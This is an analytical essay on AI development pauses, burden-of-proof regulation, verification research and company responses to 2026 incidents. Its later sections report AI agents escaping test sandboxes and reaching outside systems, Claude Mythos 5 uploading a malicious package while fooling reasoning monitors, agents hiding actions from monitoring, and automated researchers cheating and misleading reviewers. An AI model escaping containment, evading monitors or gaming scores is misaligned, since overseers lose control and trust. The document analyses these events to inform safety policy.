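| Anthropic, summer | Probably Claude's break-ins during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
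| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January or later |
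| Anthropic, autumn | Safeguards need to keep pace with capabilities | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Risk of runaway self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | First 14 days after training |

The longest training pause with a stated length is Anthropic's, at six weeks. In April, Bengio thought LawZero needed a year or two of engineering to strengthen its demonstration. Anthropic would have to repeat its pause almost nine times to cover one year, and more than 110 times to cover the 13-year wait that Dalrymple hoped to offer governments.

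But neither company was trying to give verification researchers a year. OpenAI used its 11 days to secure its systems by letting teams of agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and built restricted computing clusters. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Some of this work directly helps verification-first programmes, which also depend on nobody stealing the model.

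The pauses are also evidence of how much a developer loses by stopping. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei has called Anthropic's setbacks "costly delays". Yet Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay, less than two weeks after it went public. Other news may explain the rise, but the delay evidently did not frighten investors much. A company that loses a few weeks to each rival in turn can still keep its place, so this does not refute Greenblatt, who was writing about a pause of many years.

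Some critics think such measures are far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure, and that the driver ought to stop. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own. The fog comparison is persuasive if researchers have no idea where the danger begins. Amodei thinks they can find out by studying each model before they build the next, and if he is right, slowing down has some value.

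### Whether holding back means losing

The argument that rivals will catch up assumes that falling behind is worse than the danger of going on. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, tests this assumption with some simple games. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then adds a chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, which costs each player ten units. Your expected result depends on what both players do:

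| Choice | No danger | 50% chance of destruction | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no danger, you do better by building whatever your rival does. If destruction is certain, you always do better by holding back. If the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, your best choice is to copy your rival. When your rival holds back, you get 0 by holding back and −1 by building, and when your rival builds, you get −6 by building and −10 by holding back. Two countries in that position could agree to hold back, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

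Grace stresses that she made up the numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cites gives AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. In her game, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of destruction. That value stays positive until *p* reaches 45 per cent, so at 10 per cent the players are still in an arms race.

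However, in the game the destruction of everything is no worse than defeat by a rival. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*. Once *p* is above about 8 per cent, it is better to hold back if the rival holds back, but still better to build if the rival builds. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks extinction much worse than defeat would therefore want an agreement, but only if it could be confident that the other side was keeping it.

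Grace also replies to Greenblatt's worry about falling behind, using a more detailed model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also protects the other. In one case, the rival puts no effort into safety, and putting all of yours into it would reduce your chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero. Doing so is still the better choice, because a half-safe rival is better than an unsafe race that you might win. The model assumes that the rival will use your work, which is plausible for a published test or a cheap monitor, but less so for a gatekeeper that takes years to install.

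There is some historical precedent for restraint. Grace points out that countries with very different cultures have avoided cloning people, even though they had no explicit agreement and cloning might have made them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. But a country that gave up cloning did not have to shut down a large industry or fear that its army would fall behind within a few years. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and the American and Chinese governments regard AI as a source of national power.

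Her most useful point for this dispute is that people often wrongly assume any delay is worth almost nothing if they cannot stop AI forever. The delay, D, only has to be long enough to close the gap, which may be months for some parts of the work.

### Chips that pile up and promises that are hard to check

Companies can keep buying chips during a pause in training. Suppose they double their computing power every year and stop training for two years. They would restart with four times as many chips, so a run that would have taken eight months could take two if the work divides perfectly among them. The developers would recover six of the 24 months, so D would be 18 months. They would recover more if they had also kept improving their training methods. The first new model might also be a much larger step than usual, leaving researchers fewer intermediate models to study.

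This objection is strong against a halt that covers only large training runs, but weaker against MIRI's agreement, which would also restrict research and track chips. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, whereas Amodei wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless they have better safeguards. A cap would stop companies from using new chips to speed up research, but they could still buy chips to serve customers. Their stock of chips would therefore keep growing, and a company that broke the agreement could quickly speed up its research.

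Compliance is hard to check even within one country. OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared measure of progress. This single number is convenient, but a company could probably train a model to be much better at hacking without changing it much. OpenAI accepts that other tests are needed alongside perplexity.

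Embedded evaluators could check what is missing from the published numbers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research have found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but that they had not verified the fixes by October. Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If American companies are this wary of outsiders they chose themselves, Chinese and American inspectors will find it even harder to get access to each other's laboratories.

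Chips are easier to monitor than ideas, because large training runs need data centres that are difficult to hide, while a few researchers with a better training method are easy to hide. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested chips that provably work only in permitted places, which would make it easier for governments to trust a limit on computing power. If a verification-first programme produced such chips early, it could add to D and give the rest of the programme more time. The chips would have to be ready before the agreement that depended on them, and governments would still need to deal with the millions of ordinary chips already in use.

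### Whether a pause would slow down verification too

AI agents have greatly reduced the labour of proving programs correct. A pause that took those agents away would delay both M and T, and might leave the verification researchers no better off.

A halt to training would leave existing models available, including the agents that proved the xv6 kernel correct. MIRI's agreement would allow people to keep using current AI. OpenAI's broader pause in September also halted internal use of its most capable models, so anyone there who relied on them for proofs would have had to stop for 11 days.

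Anthropic's waiting period is better suited to verification. For 14 days the company will not use a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable, but its safety researchers may use the model immediately. A much longer wait would delay T without restricting AI help with proofs. The two kinds of research are not always easy to separate, though. Training a model to write better proofs probably makes it a better programmer too, so an evaluator would have to decide which purpose the work served.

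Losing access to future models might delay verification only slightly. In the example of the twelve-year project, a second twentyfold improvement in proving saved less than five months, so a two-year halt to new models would give the researchers far more time than they would lose. This would change if newer models could also speed up the modelling, which is the part Ammann most wants AI to help with.

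On Greenblatt's assumptions, a programme that needs nine research-years would take four and a half calendar years with AI that triples the speed of research. It would take about a year and eight months with the tenfold systems, if the company could trust them with the modelling. If a halt kept AI at the threefold level, the company would not need to trust the tenfold systems, but the halt would have to last four and a half years, 39 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay.

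## The reply that regulation can require proof of safety

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026 and when to start again. A law could take that decision away from them by requiring developers to show that every powerful new system is safe before release. At present, a government that wants to stop a release generally has to show that the system is dangerous.

### What changes when the developer has to prove safety

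Today a company that takes extra time to verify its AI risks losing customers to a less careful rival. If companies had to show good evidence of safety before selling a powerful system, the rival would have to do the same work first, and it might well want to buy the careful company's method. The adoption lag, L, would shrink to little more than the time it takes to install the method.

M might also change, because companies would have to pay for the research. One per cent of the capital spending that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned for this year would be about 30 times what Canada and Germany recently committed to LawZero.

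How the law affects D, the delay before dangerous capability, depends on which activities it makes developers postpone. A company barred from selling a system can still train it and use it for its own research. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September was a research model, not a product. To delay dangers of that kind, the law would have to cover training and internal use as well as sales.

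The law would also have to define what counts as evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments a developer could offer into four kinds: the AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. A verified gatekeeper supports the safeguards argument. But a company with a fairly weak model can use ordinary tests to argue that it is too weak, and will do so because tests are cheaper. The law would therefore create demand for verification research only if the regulator set a standard that tests cannot meet.

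### Who would carry the burden, and how far

One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they know the most about their systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that making them identify adequate safety practices is more efficient, since they have most of the expertise and only a handful of companies build frontier AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a legal argument for the same conclusion in New Zealand's case against French nuclear testing. In a non-binding dissent, Judge Weeramantry reasoned that whoever threatens irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it, and so should have to show that the activity is safe.

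The proposals differ in how much they would forbid. Under *Affirmative safety* (2024), regulators could demand positive evidence that developers understand their systems and keep certain risks below acceptable levels. *Taking control* (2023) would require similar evidence before training, and would prohibit development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer supplied it. Some people in the industry have also supported licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Sam Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing scheme.

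*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the strictest proposal. Bengio and Russell, two of its five authors, also helped to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper deals with long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to choose the plan they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. If people reward such an agent for its results and might one day withhold the reward, it has an incentive to get those people out of the way. The paper proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

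They do not offer developers a test to pass, because they doubt that any test would be valid. If a test gave the agent a real opportunity to escape, the agent might take it. If the opportunity were fake and the agent noticed, it would behave well until its release. Cohen told Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast, that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tricks work, and none would be relevant to an agent that saw through the trick.

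Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an advanced agent would not try to escape. Until then, regulators would identify forbidden systems by their dangerous capabilities and the computing power needed to train them. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. In the September 2024 interview, he already regarded chatbots as a hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning. Companies have relied more on reinforcement learning since then, so the exemption would cover few of today's leading models. LawZero's predictor has no goals to plan for and would probably stay legal, which would give it a considerable commercial advantage.

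Even a much milder bill failed in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. An early version proposed that developers provide a "positive safety determination" that excluded hazardous capabilities, as *Safety Cases* notes. The later text, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes, would have required them to assess whether a model could cause critical harm and to "take reasonable care" to prevent it.

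### Demanding what nobody can yet supply

*Taking control* concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Critics can reply that a law requiring proof would therefore be a ban, and that legislators unwilling to ban advanced AI will not pass it. The verification researchers need the law to get companies to adopt their method, but the legislators want to see the method before they pass the law.

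Cohen accepts that his rule is a ban for now. He argues that governments cannot wait for a safe design before they regulate, because by then somebody may have built an unsafe one. His argument is consistent, but it does nothing to persuade a reluctant legislature. The regulation of American car exhausts is better evidence that legislators will sometimes demand a method before it exists.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example of technology-forcing regulation, which obliges an industry to find new solutions to a technical problem. Congress required new cars to emit 90 per cent less of the main pollutants by the mid-1970s. It set limits in grams per mile and let the companies choose how to meet them. Lawmakers knew the necessary technology did not exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile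 Source Emission Control Program*, a history from MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls. In a 1970 interview reprinted in the Congressional Record, Senator Cooper, whose committee handled the bill, argued that without fixed standards "you won't get the maximum effort" from the companies.

The carmakers protested that the limits were impossible. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes their association's warning that manufacturers would have to shut down, and Lee Iacocca of Ford's claim that the bill threatened the entire American economy. Five manufacturers then applied to suspend the 1975 limits. The Environmental Protection Agency refused at first, but a court sent the case back, and the agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) gave them another year, with looser limits in the meantime. By March 1975 the companies were seeking a further year for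 their 1977 models, according to a *Science* article in the Congressional Record (1975). Congress rewrote the timetable in 1977.

The agency's chronology, *Milestones*, gives the original limits. The last column shows what Congress settled on in 1977:

| Pollutant | Limit in the 1970 Act | Original model year | Limit and model year after 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams per mile | 1975 | 0.41 in 1980 |
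| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile | 1975 | 3.4 in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile | 1976 | 1.0 in 1981 |

So two of the limits took effect five and six years late, and Congress weakened the third. But even the looser interim limits led carmakers to change their cars. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that almost all carmakers installed catalytic converters in 1975, and a more advanced type between 1979 and 1981. The rules had only a minor effect on total sales of new cars.

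### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The 1970 Act is stronger evidence about L than about M. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s. The carmakers did not install it, and the government accused them of conspiring to keep such devices off the market. The Act made them improve and mass-produce an existing invention, whereas nobody has even a rudimentary proof that a general-purpose AI agent is safe.

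Some parts of the verification agenda are closer to Houdry's catalytic converter. A law could require a verified kernel such as seL4 on the servers that hold a model's parameters. Such a law would spread a method that already works, which is what the Clean Air Act did best.

Compliance is also much easier to define for a car than for an AI system. An inspector can measure the grams of carbon monoxide from an exhaust pipe, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI system. Even so, a manufacturer can cheat an exhaust test. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official tests and reduced emissions during them. Its engineers had to write that software deliberately, whereas Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to work out how to do this on its own.

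Delay also matters more for AI. While carmakers negotiated extensions to the 1970 pollution limits, they could keep selling cars that exceeded them, and Americans breathed dirtier air for a few more years. An AI law that likewise let companies sell anything until a deadline would leave dangerous systems in use each time the regulator postponed the deadline. Under Cohen's rule, by contrast, companies could not sell a system until they produced the proof, so each failure to produce it would extend the wait. The regulator would also be under more pressure to give in, because the companies would be losing sales every day.

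Finally, a country can clean up its own air without much help from abroad. The 1970 limits applied to every new car sold in the United States, including imports, and a polluting car in another country did little harm in Los Angeles. An American law on AI would not stop a Chinese developer whose system could do damage anywhere, so unless China adopted something similar, the law could gain no more time than a pause by every American company would.

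### How proofs entered aviation

Aviation regulators brought formal methods into use without requiring them. A company seeking approval for an airliner's software normally follows DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept. It grades software from A to E by how serious a failure would be. For level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, the company has to meet 71 objectives, many of which companies have traditionally met by testing. A supplement issued in 2011, DO-333, explains how a company can use proofs in place of some tests. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on its A380.

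The regulators did not need to know in advance that proofs would work. They required so much evidence that manufacturers had a reason to look for cheaper or better ways of producing it, and the standard allowed for proofs once engineers had shown they were practical. A regulator could treat AI the same way, by requiring strong evidence now and later accepting a verified gatekeeper in place of some tests. This largely avoids the circularity, but it is slow. The 1992 version of the standard mentioned formal methods only briefly as an alternative, and detailed guidance took another 19 years.

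DO-178C still does not require a proof or a number. Regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, but the standard does not treat level A as a failure rate for the software. Dalrymple and colleagues want an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome, so they are asking for more from AI than regulators ask from the software that flies a passenger jet.

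The aviation approach also requires engineers to trace code back to a written statement of what it is supposed to do, and nobody can do this for the parameters of a trained network. A gatekeeper with a written specification would suit this approach much better than the model behind it would.

### What the rules now require

None of the main rules for frontier developers requires a formal proof or a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe:

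| Rule | What leading developers have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
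| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Make disclosures and protect whistleblowers; later, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

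The European rules come closest to putting the burden of proof on developers. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the companies write their own criteria for "acceptable", and they can rely on tests and expert judgement.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor. The auditors will check whether a company keeps to its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If a company promised to put a verified gatekeeper around its model, an auditor would have to check that it had done so.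 But a company can promise less, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. The highest fine, for a repeated violation, is $3 million, or less than 0.004 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it went public.

The White House accord is weaker still. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps", but doing so would make audits compulsory without requiring proofs. An executive order signed in the spring or summer of 2026 lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday reports that this is voluntary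 too.

### The bills in Congress, and the calendar

Most of the bills before Congress would strengthen the government's power to stop a system without making developers prove that it is safe. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to find the risk first, and might not find it in a dangerous model that behaves well in tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a similar power to block releases, which companies could challenge in court.

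*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules for reviewing models. Developers would then need approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The agency would decide what evidence to accept, so this is the bill that could most easily lead to a demand for formal guarantees.

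It had little chance in the Republican Congress, and the November elections have improved its prospects only somewhat. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump.

The dates of the existing laws and the research programmes fit together well. ARIA's cybersecurity projects are due to finish at the end of November 2027, and the Illinois audit requirement starts a month later. Companies could then show verified components to their first auditors, although no law will require them to do so. A guaranteed Scientist AI would take longer. If it is ready in October 2029, as assumed earlier, the audit requirement will have been in force for 21 months.

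A new federal law modelled on the Clean Air Act would probably be too slow if timelines are short. If Congress passed one at the end of 2027 and gave AI companies the four to five years that carmakers originally had, the deadline would fall around 2032, before any extensions. That is about three years too late for Greenblatt's four-year scenario. To help in that scenario, the law would have to make developers wait for a proof of safety from the day it took effect, and Congress would have to pass it before anyone had such a proof to offer.

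## The reply that late methods can still be adopted

A law that came three years too late for Greenblatt's scenario could still be useful. If people had got through those years safely, they would still be living with dangerous AI, and developers would be building stronger systems. A verified method could protect people from those systems, so the researchers' real deadline would be later than T + D.

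The value of a late method depends on how the risk is spread over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that dangerous AI carries a 5 per cent risk of irreversible catastrophe each year, and that a verified method would cut this to 1 per cent. Over ten years, the total risk is about 40 per cent without the method and 10 per cent if developers use it from the start. If they adopt it three years late, the risk is about 20 per cent, which is still half the risk without it. But if nearly all the danger falls in the first few months, a method that is three years late would prevent almost none of it.

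Even if a late method would still help, it needs another opportunity to be adopted. This could happen if danger rises in steps, an accident creates demand for the method, AI researchers finish the work, or present AI stalls and a new kind replaces it.

### One threshold after another

OpenAI already plans for danger that rises in steps. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for those at the "Critical" level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a newer proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability, but leave open who would enforce this.

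If development goes this way, each level has its own T. A gatekeeper that comes too late for AI that can break into companies might be in time for AI that can run a research laboratory unaided. But the gap between the two levels must be longer than the method's delay. If the levels arrive in 2029 and 2034, a method that is ready in 2032 is too late for the first but in time for the second. If AI at the first level speeds up research so much that the second arrives in 2030, the method is too late for both.

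Developers also have to know when they have reached a level. OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from its internal code. A company could therefore reach a level without its rivals or the government finding out.

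At the first level, OpenAI would mainly ask how well people can monitor a model, which does not require a proof. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so developers might need something else at the higher levels. A proof checker works equally well whether or not people can follow the AI's reasoning. This is a good reason to expect more interest in verification later, at least for tasks where people can write down what they want.

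By the time verified methods are ready, companies may have built their businesses around systems without guarantees. The models should be fairly easy to replace, because developers already replace them so often. As Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor. Customers' ways of working are harder to change. A hospital that has given AI agents free access to its records for three years would have to redesign much of its work before a gatekeeper could check every action. It is also impossible to recall a model once thieves have copied its parameters or its developer has published them.

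### What the companies adopted after the summer of 2026

An accident might make developers want a method they had ignored. The incidents of July to September 2026 are a fair test of this, because OpenAI's agents and Claude reached outside systems without permission but did no irreversible damage. Anthropic reported three break-ins, found a fourth that had happened in January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

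The companies responded within weeks and spent a lot of money. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the monitoring works. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

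Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the command runs, and asked outside testers to confirm before each test that their environments were sealed. OpenAI went further with its own training and, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access.

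Most of these measures have a possible counterpart in verification:

| What went wrong | What the companies did | What verification might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaped through an unknown software flaw | Isolated untrusted code more strongly and set AI agents to look for weaknesses | A verified kernel or sandbox |
| A misconfigured test left the internet open | Cut training off from the internet (OpenAI); required checks before each test (Anthropic) | A proof that the configuration leaves no route out |
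| Agents carried on with harmful actions | Added classifiers and live monitors | A gatekeeper, for actions whose harm people can specify |
| Some training tasks rewarded cheating | Reviewed the tasks and repaired or removed them | Nothing close to ready |

Neither company's account mentions adopting anything in the last column. Anthropic did begin requiring its training tasks and rewards to meet an agreed specification, but that was in the spring, before it disclosed the break-ins, and it enforces the rule through software changes and reviews. It had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

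The companies adopted what their engineers could install quickly. ARIA's cybersecurity teams could not start before September, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had described most of their new safeguards. seL4 was already available, but a small kernel cannot simply replace the software that runs an AI data centre. The accidents therefore cut the adoption lag, L, to a few weeks for methods that were already usable, but could not bring M forward for the rest.

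The companies also probably didn't need proofs to fix these particular failures. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Its new live monitors reliably caught the same kind of behaviour when it tested them.

Another of Anthropic's results is more encouraging for verification. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later tested monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed this incident because the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated convinced them. A gatekeeper that blocked all traffic except to a short list of addresses would not have relied on the model's reasoning. But an ordinary firewall can apply the same rule, and a proof would add only the assurance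 that the firewall has no hidden flaw. That assurance will become more valuable as AI gets better at finding such flaws.

### OpenAI's statement on safety cases

The accidents did help one idea that companies had been slow to adopt. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that developers can yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI shows new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

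*Safety cases for frontier AI* had recommended safety cases in October 2024, nearly two years before the accident. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI had reported introducing them. So an accident can lead a company to adopt a neglected safety method, which is what advocates of late adoption need to show.

But OpenAI adopted a much weaker form than Greenblatt had in mind. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company uses or releases the finished model. The guidelines recommend cleaning up training tasks, isolating models, monitoring them live and keeping records that nobody can alter. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The people responsible for the run would also answer for the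 safety case in their performance reviews. The rules are sensible, but every reviewer they name works for the company. Mowshowitz does not know whether the rules would be enough, though he thinks a company that fully carried them out would be far ahead of present practice.

The rules could still let a team with a verified sandbox cite the proof in its safety case in place of some tests, much as aircraft manufacturers did under DO-178C. Mowshowitz also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could extend such a rule beyond one company.

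However, nobody should plan on an accident of the right size. If it is too small, developers will make ordinary repairs and carry on, which is roughly what happened in 2026. If it is too large, nobody will be able to adopt anything. An accident that makes developers want proofs must also leave enough time to finish them, unless researchers have done most of the work beforehand.

### AI researchers who finish the programme

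Greenblatt expects the greatest acceleration of research only after AI surpasses top human experts, which is too late for his purposes. But if that AI does no irreversible harm at first, it could still complete a half-finished theory. If a verification-first programme had 20 years of research left and AI sped up research thirtyfold, the rest would take eight months. Work that people do now would still be useful, because it would give the AI a good statement of the problem to start from.

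This would suit programmes whose results are mainly mathematical. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, for example, aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that researchers could use to prove that a design is aligned. A proof checker could confirm the theorems, but not that the theory described the AI systems companies were building.

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, is pessimistic about handing such research to AI. In early 2025 he argued that in the most likely disaster, an AI that is not scheming produces alignment research that looks right but is subtly wrong, nobody notices, and a company relies on it to build a far more capable AI. He has also argued that people who do not understand a problem well enough to judge a human expert's work on it will do no better with an AI's.

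Wentworth's objection is strongest where nobody can check the work. An AI that both chose the definitions and proved the theorems could complete the programme and leave people with a correct proof about the wrong thing.

### Anthropic's test of automated alignment researchers

The best evidence so far on whether AI can do alignment research comes from work that is easy to score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces problems such as flattery and political bias in other models with little human help. In a larger study published by Anthropic that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models (2 to 7 billion parameters). These included deception, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed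 to defeat a model's safeguards.

For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a more capable model.

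The score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

**(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)**

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 5 per cent on another would score 20 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent under an ordinary average.

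The agents made progress on all ten problems, and for each one their top-scoring method also improved results on a test they had never worked on. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the human result. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent.

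The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either failed to help or damaged the model's other abilities too much. The check for such damage reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the small models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by up to 12 points.

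Another experiment comes closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score in simulated conversations to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. If AI can reliably align a slightly stronger successor, developers could in principle repeat the process with each new model, but one success between two similar models is weak evidence that the process would keep working over many generations.

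Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these the agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods reported as winners involved cheating. However, the monitor and the final reviewer were also Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared some of the agents' blind spots, and the researchers do not think the agents were trying hard to avoid detection.

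The study's main limit for verification-first programmes is that every problem in it came with a score. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Finding proofs resembles the study's tasks because a checker can clearly accept or reject each attempt. Writing a world model has no such check, and Wentworth's worry about plausible mistakes applies to it in full. The study therefore adds to other evidence that AI could finish the proofs in an incomplete programme, but it offers little evidence about whether AI could do the modelling.

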